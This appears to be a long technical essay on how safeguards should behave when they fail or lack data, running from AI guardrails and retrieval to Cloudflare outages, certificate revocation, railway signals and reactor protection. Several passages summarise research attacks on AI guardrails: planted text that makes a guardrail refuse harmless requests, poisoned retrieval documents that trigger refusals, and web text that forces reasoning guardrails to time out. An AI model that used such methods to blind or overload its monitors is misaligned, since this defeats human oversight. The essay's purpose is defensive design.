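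Instructions strongly affect whether a model makes unsupported claims when evidence is missing. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 reference material that often covered only part of a three-part question. By default, the model made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts. When told to answer only from the material and point out any gaps, it made none. The pilot had only 30 cases, but the instruction is easy to add.

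Instructions to abstain are much less effective against false evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. Small models that reliably abstained when evidence was missing did not reliably abstain when it was misleading. Stronger models are vulnerable too. When *EarthRecord* altered one satellite's data, 53.5% of previously right answers became wrong and followed the altered data, even though comparing it with data from other satellites would have exposed the change. A sufficiency check does not catch this, because the evidence is complete but wrong.

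### Guardrails that read retrieved text

Even accurate, harmless documents can change a guardrail's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two open OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. Each guardrail judged 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average (range 3% to 24%), and 72% of the changes turned a right verdict into a wrong one. When the guardrails judged models' responses, 8.4% of verdicts changed. In a hand-labelled sample of 150 of those changes, 64% were for the worse.

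On harmless queries that sound dangerous, the passages changed about 14% of verdicts, mostly for the better. Both results suggest that harmless text makes these guardrails more likely to return a verdict of "safe". This resembles failing open, but the guardrail reports no fault, so no default applies. One passage was enough to cause most of the changes.

Neither remedy that She and colleagues tried helped much. Longer reasoning reduced the changes for GPT-oss-120B by about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on responses. With longer reasoning, GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before giving a verdict in around 20% of cases, so an operator would need a default for those. Telling the guardrails to ignore the passages reduced changes for three of the five on queries and all five on responses. But for four guardrails, this instruction increased the share of query changes that were for the worse.

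It is probably better to check the user's question before attaching any documents. The documents need a separate check because they may contain hidden instructions, and the combined text needs a third because some harm appears only when question and documents are put together. An operator can run all three checks and block if any of them finds harm, but this produces more false positives. Guardrails newer than these may give more consistent verdicts. The test is easy to repeat because counting changed verdicts requires no labelled data.

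### Evidence that has expired

An accurate document can become outdated by the time a model retrieves it. Rashtchian and Juan's 2025 article discusses how many food allergens US law requires on labels. The answer is nine, because sesame joined the list in 2023. A page from 2022 that lists eight would count as sufficient context and lead to a wrong answer. The prompt that Joren and colleagues use to rate sufficiency includes the date of the question, but that date helps only if the documents are dated too.

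A useful record includes both the date somebody last confirmed the fact and the date the system last copied it. A database that synchronises every night can put yesterday's date on information nobody has checked for ten years, so expiry should run from the last confirmation.

A match in an outdated list of illegal images is still good evidence, because the image is still illegal. The absence of a match is weaker evidence, because the list lacks images identified since its last update. With an outdated list of permissions, the risk is in relying on a match, because someone may have withdrawn the permission.

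Old data is better than none as long as acting on it does less harm than the default. In the image example, passing unmatched files does less harm than blocking them only while the list covers at least half of the harmful uploads. If coverage starts at 60% and falls by one percentage point a day without updates, the operator can use the old list for ten days. After that, the operator should treat unmatched files as unexamined but still block matches. The operator can estimate how fast coverage falls by checking how many of today's matches appear in last week's copy of the list.

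### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. It killed at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Bloomberg's sources included officials involved in an internal Pentagon review.

CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese broadcaster's summary of US reports, says US intelligence had classed the site of an Iranian primary school as military years before the attack on it, and nobody had corrected the record. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven, Palantir's battlefield intelligence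 platform, to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), so this account may change. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

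If the reports are right, staff relied on a check for outdated data that no part of the system performed. The lookup returned a record, so nothing triggered a default. An expiry rule could have triggered one by treating a target's military status as unknown until someone confirmed it against recent images, and an unknown status should stop a missile strike.

### Choosing a default for each result

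Weak results are easy to overlook because a search set to return five passages will return five even if none are useful. Image matching has a similar problem. *Perceptual hashing technology*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, explains that hashing designed to find similar images can match pictures of different things that look alike.

A model can sometimes answer even when its sources conflict. Shan and colleagues call for abstention only when the conflict bears on the question and nothing in the evidence resolves it, as when a size chart gives a jacket's length as 52 cm and the product details give 55 cm. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) calls for an answer when one conclusion is clearly better supported, for example when randomised trials support it and preliminary findings contradict it. A model may also miss the conflict. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models relied on one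 source without comparing it with the others.

| Search result | When fetching evidence for an answer | When looking up a rule or a list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | Search again in other words, then abstain and name the missing part | If the list passed its loading tests, treat "no match" as weak evidence of safety and run the other checks. If it did not, record "not examined" and apply the default for a failed check. If the action needs a permission, stop |
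| Low relevance | Search again, and answer only if the text is sufficient | Send a near match to a person, and treat a loosely related rule as no rule |
| Conflicting | Use the clearly better-supported source and mention the disagreement, or abstain if neither is clearly better | Apply the stricter entry until a person settles the conflict |
| Expired | Look for a newer source. If there is none, give the old answer with its date where a mistake would do little harm, and otherwise abstain | Keep blocking matches with known illegal files, treat "no match" as not examined, and ignore old permissions |

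## Internet security filters, and attackers who trigger the default

Internet security filters need fresh data because attackers change their tactics quickly. The systems that deliver this data within minutes can also spread bad data just as fast. This happened on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites. The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic did not recover until 14:30.

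### One bad file, two kinds of failure

Cloudflare's Bot Management product scores every request by how likely it is to come from a program rather than a person. Site owners write rules that use the score, for example to block bots. The model that computes the score needs a file listing its features, which are the traits of a request it uses as input. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare copies it to all its machines.

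Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05. The query asked for the columns of a table without specifying which database it meant. Before the change it could see only one copy of the table, but afterwards it could also see the underlying copies, so the file filled up with duplicate rows. Cloudflare's proxy, the software that passes traffic between visitors and sites, had room for 200 features. The model used about 60, so the limit had looked generous. (Doubling 60 gives only 120, so the query presumably returned several rows for each feature.)

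Cloudflare was partway through replacing its proxy, and the two versions failed differently. The new one had no code to handle a file over the limit, so it crashed and visitors got error pages. The old one kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Sites on the old proxy that used the score to block bots then blocked human visitors too, while sites that did not use the score were unaffected.

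Nobody had chosen either result. The new proxy crashed because its code did not handle a failure to load the file. The old proxy stored a missing score as an ordinary number, which counted against the visitor. A log that records an unread page as clean has the same flaw, but there the false value counts in the page's favor.

Some of Cloudflare's other products failed in more sensible ways that day. Access, which checks logins to companies' internal applications, showed an error page to anyone it could not authenticate and left existing sessions alone. The email filter lost a source of sender reputation data and kept delivering mail with less accurate spam detection. But Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human, also guarded the login page of Cloudflare's dashboard. When it failed, customers who were not already logged in could not reach the settings they might have used to turn off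 a bot rule.

### Old data first, then a choice for each product

A second outage followed on 5 December, when a change to a security tool disrupted 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan published two weeks later, identifies two defaults that could have contained the November failure. The program that read the feature file could have fallen back on validated values, and the proxy could have let traffic through when the bot module crashed.

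Cloudflare completed the programme in spring 2026. Where possible, its systems now fail stale, meaning they keep using the old configuration when they cannot read a new one. If there is no usable old configuration, each product fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none, and Bot Management fails open.

Failing stale suits this case well. In November, the engineers fixed the problem by restoring an earlier version of the file by hand, and an automatic fallback would have done the same about three hours sooner. But a detector running on an old file slowly falls behind the bots, so the operator needs an alarm on the file's age in case updates stop unnoticed.

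The fallback also works only if the machine can detect that the new file is bad. A file with 60 well-formed but wrong features would load normally. Cloudflare's answer is to release configuration changes gradually and reverse them if traffic suffers, as it already did with new software.

Failing open is a reasonable last resort for most sites, because a few hours of extra bots do less harm than being offline. Failing closed might be better for a site that is selling concert tickets or that criminals are attacking with stolen passwords. The December plan proposed letting traffic pass with "a passable classification". If that means an ordinary score, customers' rules could not distinguish unchecked traffic from checked traffic. A separate "not scored" value would let each site decide how to handle unchecked traffic.

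Google Cloud had a similar accident five months before Cloudflare's. Willison (2025) quotes Google's incident report on Service Control, a component that checks requests against policies such as usage quotas. On 12 June 2025, a policy change with unintended blank fields reached Google's databases, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blanks and crashed repeatedly in every region. Google had released the faulty code one region at a time, but the code never ran during the rollout because only a policy change could trigger it. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) lists the incident's duration as 7 hours 27 minutes.

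In its report, Google also committed to dividing Service Control into separate modules that fail open, so that a broken check no longer stops requests. This does little harm when the check enforces a quota, since some customers will exceed their allowance for a few hours. But if a check on who may read a database fails open, unauthorized people could read it. Dividing the component allows the two checks to have different defaults.

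### Monitors that an attacker can blind

Both companies moved towards failing open after accidents. Researchers who study deliberate attacks have often drawn the opposite lesson. One early statement of this view concerns intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of a break-in. Many are passive. They receive a copy of the traffic and raise an alarm, but the traffic reaches its destination whether or not they are working.

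Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, call a passive monitor "inherently fail-open". An attacker who crashes it or exhausts its resources can then attack the network undetected. Firewalls, by contrast, stand in the path of the traffic, so a well-designed one leaves the network unreachable when it crashes. Choosing a passive monitor therefore makes fail-open the default, however the monitor is configured.

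Ptacek and Newsham also describe a failure that no default addresses. A monitor has to predict how the target computer will interpret each packet, or small unit of data. The prediction can be wrong because the target runs different software, or because it ran out of memory and discarded the packet. If the monitor accepts a packet that the target rejects, or the reverse, the two reconstruct different messages, and the harmful one may appear only at the target. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial systems and found all four vulnerable to every kind of attack they describe.

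Better parsing alone would not have solved this, because some of the information the monitor needs is never in the traffic. The image-scaling attacks on AI systems described earlier exploit the same gap between what a safeguard reads and what the system it protects receives. Unlike a passive monitor, a filter in the path of the traffic can block anything ambiguous.

### Requests too large to inspect

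AWS WAF, Amazon's web application firewall, checks requests before they reach a site. It inspects the first 8 KB or 16 KB of a request's body by default, depending on the service it protects, and customers can raise this limit to 64 KB on some services. If the firewall allows the request, AWS forwards all of it, including the part that the firewall could not inspect.

If a filter has a limit of 8,192 bytes and a request body is 9,000 bytes long, the filter doesn't read the last 808 bytes. The 16 KB default also applies to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, which connects AI agents to tools. A long request from an agent could easily exceed 16 KB, which is about 2,700 words of English.

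Customers choose among three ways to treat an oversized request. Their effect depends on whether the rule blocks bad requests or allows good ones.

| Setting | Rule that blocks attacks, in a firewall that otherwise allows | Rule that allows approved requests, in a firewall that otherwise blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | Blocks if the inspected part contains an attack | Allows if the inspected part meets the rule |
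| Match | Blocks without applying the rule's test | Allows without applying the rule's test |
| No match | Lets the request past this rule | Blocks, unless another rule allows it |

"Match" fails open in the last column, even though it sounds strict. AWS makes customers choose a setting when they create a rule in its web console. Outside the console, the default is Continue, which returns a normal result after reading only part of the input.

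With Continue, an attacker can place harmful content beyond the part that the firewall inspects. Blocking everything over the limit closes that gap but also stops legitimate traffic. AWS warns that one of its ready-made rules may block legitimate requests over 8,192 bytes. Almost every scanned letter is larger than that, so the rule would block nearly all of the document assistant's uploads.

AWS generally advises sites to write narrow rules that allow the large requests they need and to block the rest. The operator of the document assistant could allow large requests only at the upload address and only from logged-in users. The firewall would not inspect the uploaded files in full, so the operator would need a second check that does.

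### Certificate checks that browsers ignored

For years, web browsers had a fail-open default that almost any attacker who needed it could trigger. A certificate ties a website's name to a public key, which lets the browser confirm that it has reached the right site. If somebody steals the matching private key, the organisation that issued the certificate can revoke it, but browsers then need a way to check for the revocation. One method is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the browser queries the issuer about each certificate as it connects.

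When a revocation check got no answer, browsers generally accepted the certificate. This is called "soft-fail", while rejecting the certificate is called "hard-fail". Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012). He argued that a check that works 99% of the time is worthless if the other 1% contains the cases that matter.

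He argues that a stolen key helps an attacker against a browser only if they can intercept traffic between the user and the site. Such an attacker usually runs a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, works inside an internet provider or controls a country's cables, and so can also block the browser's revocation check with the issuer. Attackers who can divert the site's traffic but not the user's other connections can't block the check, but they can often get new certificates in the site's name, so revoking the old one does not stop them. The blocked checks are an extreme case of the attacker-induced failures in the earlier calculation.

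Langley did not favour hard-fail either. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) gives several reasons:

- Hotel Wi-Fi often asks guests to log in on a secure page while blocking everything else, including the issuer's server. With hard-fail, guests could not log in.
- Ordinary network faults would make working sites unreachable at random.
- An attacker could take down many websites at once by overloading a single issuer's server.

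He does defend soft-fail for checking signed programs, because someone who emails a malicious program to a stranger usually has no control over the stranger's network and so can't block the check. Soft-fail is useless in a browser because the attacker it is meant to stop can block the check.

Chrome eventually began sending users a list of important revocations in advance. To defeat this, an attacker has to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking a single revocation check during an attack. But according to Mozilla's *CRLite*, recent Chrome lists held only about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%. The dangerous ones are hard to pick out because around half of all revocations have no stated reason.

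Mozilla's CRLite system for Firefox compresses all the revocations Mozilla knows of into an average download of 300 kB a day, and Firefox updates its local copy every 12 hours. Mozilla turned it on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and stopped using OCSP for the most basic type of certificate in version 142. CRLite also made browsing faster. As it came to handle 80% of checks, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

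Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of certificates, switched off its OCSP service, which had been handling about 340 billion requests a month, on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, since each request revealed to the issuer which site someone at a particular IP address was visiting.

A browser that keeps a local list fails stale. If one update doesn't arrive, the browser uses data that is a day old instead of half a day old, and the user notices nothing.

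Shorter certificate lifetimes reduce the need for revocation. If a certificate expires after a few days, the issuer can decline to renew it instead of revoking it. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, this replaces exclusion with permission. The system still fails closed, but only once the certificate expires, so an issuer can be offline for hours without harming anyone.

Let's Encrypt is cutting the lifetime of its certificates from 90 days to 45. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) doubts that this achieves much when attackers need only minutes. That criticism seems fair for a 45-day lifetime, though the change at least limits how long a stolen key stays useful if every other mechanism fails. APNIC also notes that published revocation lists can be days out of date.

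### Attacks that make a safeguard refuse

Attackers can also exploit a safeguard that fails closed by tricking it into acting against legitimate users. Ptacek and Newsham warned in 1998 that this could happen to intrusion detection systems with automatic countermeasures, often without anyone noticing, and AI safeguards have the same weakness.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched for short pieces of text that would make a safeguard reject harmless requests. With full access to the guardrail Llama Guard 3, they found text of about 30 characters that made it reject more than 97% of harmless requests. On GPT-4o, without access to the model's internals, they never got the rejection rate above 16%. An attacker also has to get the text into the victim's requests, for instance by tampering with a saved prompt template on the victim's computer. These models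 are now old, so the figures are of historical interest. The two defences that Zhang and colleagues tried worked badly, leaving Llama Guard catching less than 30% of harmful requests.

An attacker can trigger a refusal without access to the victim's computer if the AI system reads public documents. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted documents in collections that AI systems search for answers. The planted text triggered the model's safety training, so the model refused to answer harmless questions. This worked on more than 60% of the targeted questions in many settings, although the planted documents made up at most about 0.1% of the collection. GPT-4 refused 79% of targeted questions on one dataset and about 25% on the other two. Changing the default for failed checks would not help, because no check fails in this attack.

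The most recent measurements concern guardrails that run out of time. Many guardrails for AI agents are language models that reason in writing before giving a verdict. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Shield to Target* that text on a web page can make such a guardrail reason for far longer than normal. They gave a shopping agent ten tasks on a test site and limited each guardrail review to 30 seconds.

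| Condition | Tasks completed | Reviews that timed out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, timeout allows the action | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, timeout blocks the action | 3 of 10 | 34 |

When a timeout allowed the action, the agent entered payment details and submitted a purchase on an 11-step task in which 10 reviews had timed out. With timeouts set to block instead, the guardrail stopped 34 of 55 actions. With only ten tasks, a difference of one or two completed tasks could be chance. The agent may have done slightly better in the second row because the guardrail had fewer chances to raise false alarms.

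Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whichever default the operator picks. This is true if the attacker only wants to cause trouble, but other attackers may benefit from only one of the defaults. A dishonest shop could profit from a purchase that nobody reviewed, but it gains nothing from stopping customers' agents at the checkout. A rival who posts the text in a product review on a competitor's site would want those agents stopped. For purchases, I still think failing closed is better, since the user can complete a blocked order by hand but may struggle to recover the money from a bad one.

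On the shopping site, the attack made reviews about 28 times slower with GPT-4o-mini as the guardrail and about three times slower with a small Qwen model. Newer models may resist the attack better, but Zhou and colleagues warn that a more capable model can also follow the misleading text more closely. A conventional prompt-injection filter did not catch the text because it reads like an ordinary safety analysis.

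### When each default can be exploited

Three facts decide whether a default is exploitable: who can cause the failure, whether they can aim it, and who gets hurt.

| Safeguard | Who can cause the failure | Can they aim it? | Hurt if it fails open | Hurt if it fails closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare's bot scores | Mainly Cloudflare, by mistake | No | Sites that bots visit | Sites and all their visitors |
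| AWS's firewall, oversized requests | Any sender | Yes, at the sender's own request | The site | The sender, and honest users with large requests |
| Online certificate checks | Whoever controls the user's connection, or overloads the issuer | Yes, at one user or one issuer | The user | The user, or every site with that issuer's certificates |
| A guardrail that reads web pages | Anyone who can put text on a page | Partly, at agents that read the page | The agent's user | The agent's user, and others who share the guardrail |

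An attacker can exploit a fail-open default if they can make the check fail for their own request, or for a victim at a chosen moment. Outsiders could not have put duplicate rows into Cloudflare's database, which is one reason failing open is acceptable there, but they could still have taken advantage of an outage they noticed.

An attacker can exploit a fail-closed default if they can make the check fail for other people. If a malformed file breaks only the check on that file, blocking it stops the attacker's file and affects no one else.

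So one safeguard may need two defaults. If a single letter crashes the document assistant's parser while other letters go through normally, the assistant should hold that letter. If text recognition is down for everyone, the operator has to weigh the harm of passing unread letters against the harm of stopping the service. An attacker can turn the first situation into the second by sending enough difficult letters, and most of the defences below are meant to prevent that.

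### Limiting the damage

A rate limit caps how much of a safeguard's capacity one sender can use. Suppose the document assistant can check 20 letters at a time and gives up on any letter that takes longer than 30 seconds. One sender can keep it fully occupied by submitting 40 letters a minute that are slow enough to reach that limit. If each account may have only two letters in progress, the attacker needs ten accounts to do the same.

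Retries make such attacks easier. If the assistant retries every timed-out check once, each slow letter takes up a place for a minute, so 20 letters a minute are enough. Honest users also add to the load. After Cloudflare restored its feature file in November, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard and made it partly unavailable again. Retries should therefore count towards a sender's limit.

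*Isolation* keeps one user's failure from reaching others. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, four AI workers shared a guardrail. One poisoned document occupied it for more than 12 minutes, and the other workers waited up to 146 seconds for their own reviews. The operator of the document assistant could split its 20 places into ten pairs and assign each account to one pair. Slow letters from one account would then delay about a tenth of users. But an ordinary rush of letters can overwhelm one pair while others are idle.

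Cloudflare now does something similar with software updates. It runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers and updates the free customers' copy first, so a bad change should reach only a small share of them before the system reverses it. This makes free customers the test group, which is fair only if they know about it.

The safeguard can also do less work for each verdict. Zhou and colleagues tested a guardrail trained to write a brief analysis and stop. Planted text alone did not make it write more. They also had to force it to continue past its usual stopping point, which an attacker who can only write on a web page cannot do. A brief analysis may miss dangers that longer reasoning would find, so this approach suits a first check better than a final one.

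Repeated failures from one sender are suspicious, but they can have an innocent cause. If 2% of ordinary letters are unreadable and the failures are independent, the chance that a sender's next three letters are all unreadable is 8 in a million, so this would happen to about one in 100,000 honest senders of three letters each. But failures are rarely independent. If 1,000 of those senders have poor scanners that make half their letters unreadable, about 125 of them will fail three times in a row. A run of failures is therefore a good reason to stop passing that sender's unreadable letters, but not to close the account.

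Operators should count failures against whatever supplied the bad input. When an attacker plants a web page that makes a guardrail time out, the user whose agent read the page is the victim, and counting the timeouts against that user would help the attacker. Counting them against the page lets the operator keep other agents away from it.

Suspicion of an attack can also mislead the people investigating an outage. During the November outage, Cloudflare's network repeatedly recovered and failed again, because the query produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the database it ran on. Its status page, which another company hosted, went down at the same time by coincidence. Staff at first suspected a large attack. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the whole pipeline by hand when many requests fail. This is sound advice whether the cause is an attack or an internal fault, but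 staff need access to do it, and Cloudflare's security systems kept some of them from the tools they needed.

Cloudflare has since built backup login routes for 18 key services and rehearsed their use with more than 200 people in April 2026. An attacker who finds an emergency route around a fail-closed safeguard can also use it to get in, so the route needs its own strict check that does not depend on the system it is meant to repair.

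## Railways, nuclear plants and process industries

Engineers who design railway signals, reactor protection or chemical plants worry mostly about accidental failures, such as a snapped wire or a dead power supply. They usually build the safeguard around a signal that is present only while conditions are safe, so losing the signal has the same effect as detecting danger.

### Track circuits

A track circuit uses the rails to detect trains. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains how the Washington Metro's version worked. A transmitter sent an audio-frequency signal into the rails at one end of each block of track, and a receiver picked it up at the other end. While the signal was strong enough and had the right pattern, it powered an electromagnet that held up a switch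 called a relay. A raised relay indicated that the block was empty. When a train entered, its wheels and axles connected the two rails and diverted the signal from the receiver, so the relay dropped and the block counted as occupied.

The relay also drops if a wire breaks or the transmitter loses power. The system then registers a train that isn't there and holds other trains back, which is inconvenient but safe. Railway engineers call this a *right-side failure*. In a *wrong-side failure*, the fault creates an unsafe condition, such as an occupied block reading as empty.

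The Metro's trains followed the same principle. The system sent speed commands only into blocks that registered as occupied, and a train that received no command had a speed limit of zero. Movement therefore depended on receiving permission, as access does under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule.

### The collision at Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station in Washington, killing nine people. The track circuit under the stopped train had failed to detect it.

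The circuit's transmitter was producing stray electrical pulses that reached the receiver through the metal equipment racks instead of the rails. The pulses resembled the real signal closely enough to keep the relay energized while a train stood in the block. The relay and the other 14 safety-critical relays that investigators tested were in good order.

On 17 June, a crew replaced a component between the rails and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to make the circuit work. From then on, the circuit missed almost every train. In later tests the fault disappeared at both 30% and 60%, so the crew had happened to choose a bad setting within the equipment's normal range.

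Nobody noticed the fault for five days because most trains had enough momentum to coast through the block. A train lost its speed commands on entering, slowed down, and got them back in the next block. Drivers were used to brief losses of this kind. On 22 June, train 214 entered the block at only about 25 mph because of heavy traffic and stopped inside it. Train 112, waiting behind it, then received commands to travel at 55 mph. The collision cut the power to the track 48 seconds later. Train 112's driver had applied the emergency brakes too late to prevent it.

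Train 214 received no command, so its fail-closed default stopped it, as designed. This left the train standing in the one place where the system could not detect it. Stopping a train is safe only if the trains behind it also stop, and the same fault had removed that protection.

The system calculated speeds only from which blocks registered as occupied at a given moment. It might have caught the error if it had also considered earlier occupancy, because a train that enters a block has to come out again. The transit authority already had software that searched recorded data for trains that had disappeared from detection. The software flagged any block that turned empty less than three seconds after the next one turned occupied, which is too soon for a four-car train to have left. Engineers wrote it after two near-collisions in 2005 and recommended running it monthly, but the NTSB reports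 that the authority had no records of anyone doing so.

The operator of the document assistant can make a similar check with almost no effort. If ten pages go into text recognition and nine pages of text come out, one page is missing, even if every confidence score is high.

### Protection rules for reactors and colliders

US federal regulations set minimum design criteria for water-cooled nuclear reactors. General Design Criterion 23 requires a protection system to fail into a safe state if it loses power, becomes disconnected or is exposed to conditions such as fire, steam or radiation. Designers may choose a different state if they can show that it is acceptable.

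That flexibility is useful because no single response to a power cut suits a whole reactor. In many designs, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power cut drops the rods and stops the chain reaction. But the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the regulations list removing that heat as a separate safety function. Many cooling systems rely on electric pumps, so they need a backup power supply.

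Besides losing electricity output, a false shutdown therefore puts the plant through a sudden change and makes it depend on its cooling equipment. US plants generally have four hours to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of any unplanned activation of the protection system while the chain reaction is running. They must also send it a written report within 60 days, even if the signal was false. To avoid false shutdowns, reactors commonly measure each important quantity through several separate channels and shut down only when at least two of them signal a shutdown.

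The criteria may soon change. In July 2026, the NRC proposed updating them and letting plants deviate from them without a formal exemption, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when the NRC finalised a narrower rule on test data. That rule was the first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order that prompted both, according to gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026).

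CERN's Large Hadron Collider can run only while its protection systems are working. It needs a continuous permit, which a broken sensor or a cut cable removes. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* describes the requirement more generally as staying within a region of safe states, where a state includes the energy in the beam, the currents in the magnets, the oxygen level in the tunnel and whether people have access. Some combinations are unsafe even when each reading is acceptable alone, and some routes between safe states are also unsafe. Protection systems can abort the beam or remove power as the machine approaches the edge of the region. If operators cannot tell whether a protection system is working, they cannot establish that the machine is inside the region, so the consistent response is to withdraw the permit.

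This approach still depends on which failures the designers thought of. In 2008, an electrical fault at the collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, much faster than the worst case in an earlier risk analysis. A 1980 analysis of events that could lead to collisions on the Washington Metro did not cover failures inside the track circuits.

### Voting among sensors

A chemical plant might have a sensor that should shut down a process when the pressure gets too high. The sensor can fail dangerously by sticking at a normal reading, which nobody will notice until the next test or emergency. If such failures occur at a rate of L per year, tests are T years apart, and LT is small, the chance that the sensor has failed by time t after a test is about Lt. This rises from zero just after a test to LT just before the next one, so the average chance of failure between tests is LT/2.

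A second sensor can make the plant safer or less safe, depending on how the two are combined:

- If either sensor can stop the process, protection fails only when both have failed. The chance at time t is (Lt)², which averages (LT)²/3 over the interval.
- If both sensors have to agree, one failure is enough to disable protection. The chance at time t is about 2Lt, which averages LT.

If two of three sensors must agree, protection fails when any two have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the chance that protection has failed by time t is about 3(Lt)², which averages (LT)² from time 0 to T.

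Sensors can also fail by indicating danger when there is none, which causes a *spurious trip*. Suppose each sensor does this once in ten years and repairs take a week. If either of two sensors can stop the plant, spurious trips are twice as frequent as with one. If two sensors must indicate danger before the plant stops, a spurious trip requires a second false reading in the week before someone repairs the first sensor, which is very unlikely.

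The table uses L = 0.02 per year and T = 1 year, and assumes that sensors fail independently.

| Sensors that can stop the process | Average chance of failing when needed | With L = 0.02 and T = 1 | One spurious trip every |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The only one | LT/2 | 0.01 | 10 years |
| Either of two | (LT)²/3 | 0.00013 | 5 years |
| Both of two | LT | 0.02 | 2,600 years |
| Two of three | (LT)² | 0.0004 | 870 years |

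Two of three is popular because, compared with a single sensor, it is 25 times less likely to miss a real emergency and causes far fewer spurious trips. "Either of two" misses even fewer emergencies and suits a plant where stopping does little harm. As with the thresholds calculated earlier, the choice depends on how much harm a missed danger would do and how much a needless stop would do.

### Failures with a shared cause

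The very small numbers in the table hold only if the components fail independently. A *common-cause failure* disables several redundant components at once. For example, one technician may miscalibrate all three sensors, or sludge may block all three.

Suppose 10% of dangerous failures have a cause that affects every sensor. Those failures occur at a rate of 0.002 per year, so they contribute 0.002 × 1/2 = 0.001 to the average chance of failure, however many sensors there are. The other 90% still follow the earlier formulas.

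| Sensors that can stop the process | All failures independent | 10% with a shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The only one | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.00013 | 0.0011 |
| Both of two | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| Two of three | 0.0004 | 0.0013 |

In this example, shared causes account for about 90% of the risk in an "either of two" system and three-quarters in a "two of three" system. When shared causes are included, a second sensor makes the plant about nine times safer instead of 75 times. Shared causes also make spurious trips more common. If 10% of false readings affect all the sensors, a two-of-three system trips needlessly about once every 90 years instead of once every 870.

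Adding more identical sensors hardly helps. With three sensors, any of which can stop the process, the chance of failure is still about 0.001. Testing every six months instead of every year would halve the part of that chance that comes from shared faults, provided the test can detect them. Using a different kind of sensor can help more. If that cut the proportion of faults that are shared from 10% to 2%, the chance of failure with two sensors, either of which can stop the process, would fall from 0.0011 to about 0.0003.

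US reactor engineers have been concerned about failures with a shared cause since at least 1969, according to the NRC. Software makes these failures harder to rule out because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. The NRC warns that rigorous testing can miss a design error that stays hidden until unusual conditions trigger it in redundant parts of a system. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) describes how to search computer-based protection systems for such weaknesses.

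Federal nuclear regulations count multiple failures from one occurrence as a single failure, so a designer cannot treat three identical faults with a shared cause as independent. Nuclear plants must also report any event in which one cause disabled two independent channels of a shutdown system. However, the eCFR text still lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters that the design criteria do not yet fully address.

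### Proof tests and bypasses

A proof test checks whether a safeguard would work when needed, for instance by applying high pressure to a sensor and seeing whether the valve closes. The formulas assume that the test finds every dangerous fault and that someone repairs it. If a yearly test finds only 80% of faults and the rest remain until the plant replaces the sensor after ten years, the average chance of failure for a single sensor rises from 0.01 to 0.028, and most of that risk comes from the faults the test misses.

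At Fort Totten, the routine test missed the fault. Technicians imitated a train by connecting the rails with a wire, usually near the transmitter. A maintenance crew did this on the faulty circuit in the days before the collision. The circuit detected the wire, so the crew concluded that it was safe. When investigators placed a wire in the middle of the block, the circuit did not detect it. The transit authority had issued a bulletin after the near-collisions in 2005 that required a test in the middle for this reason, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about the procedure.

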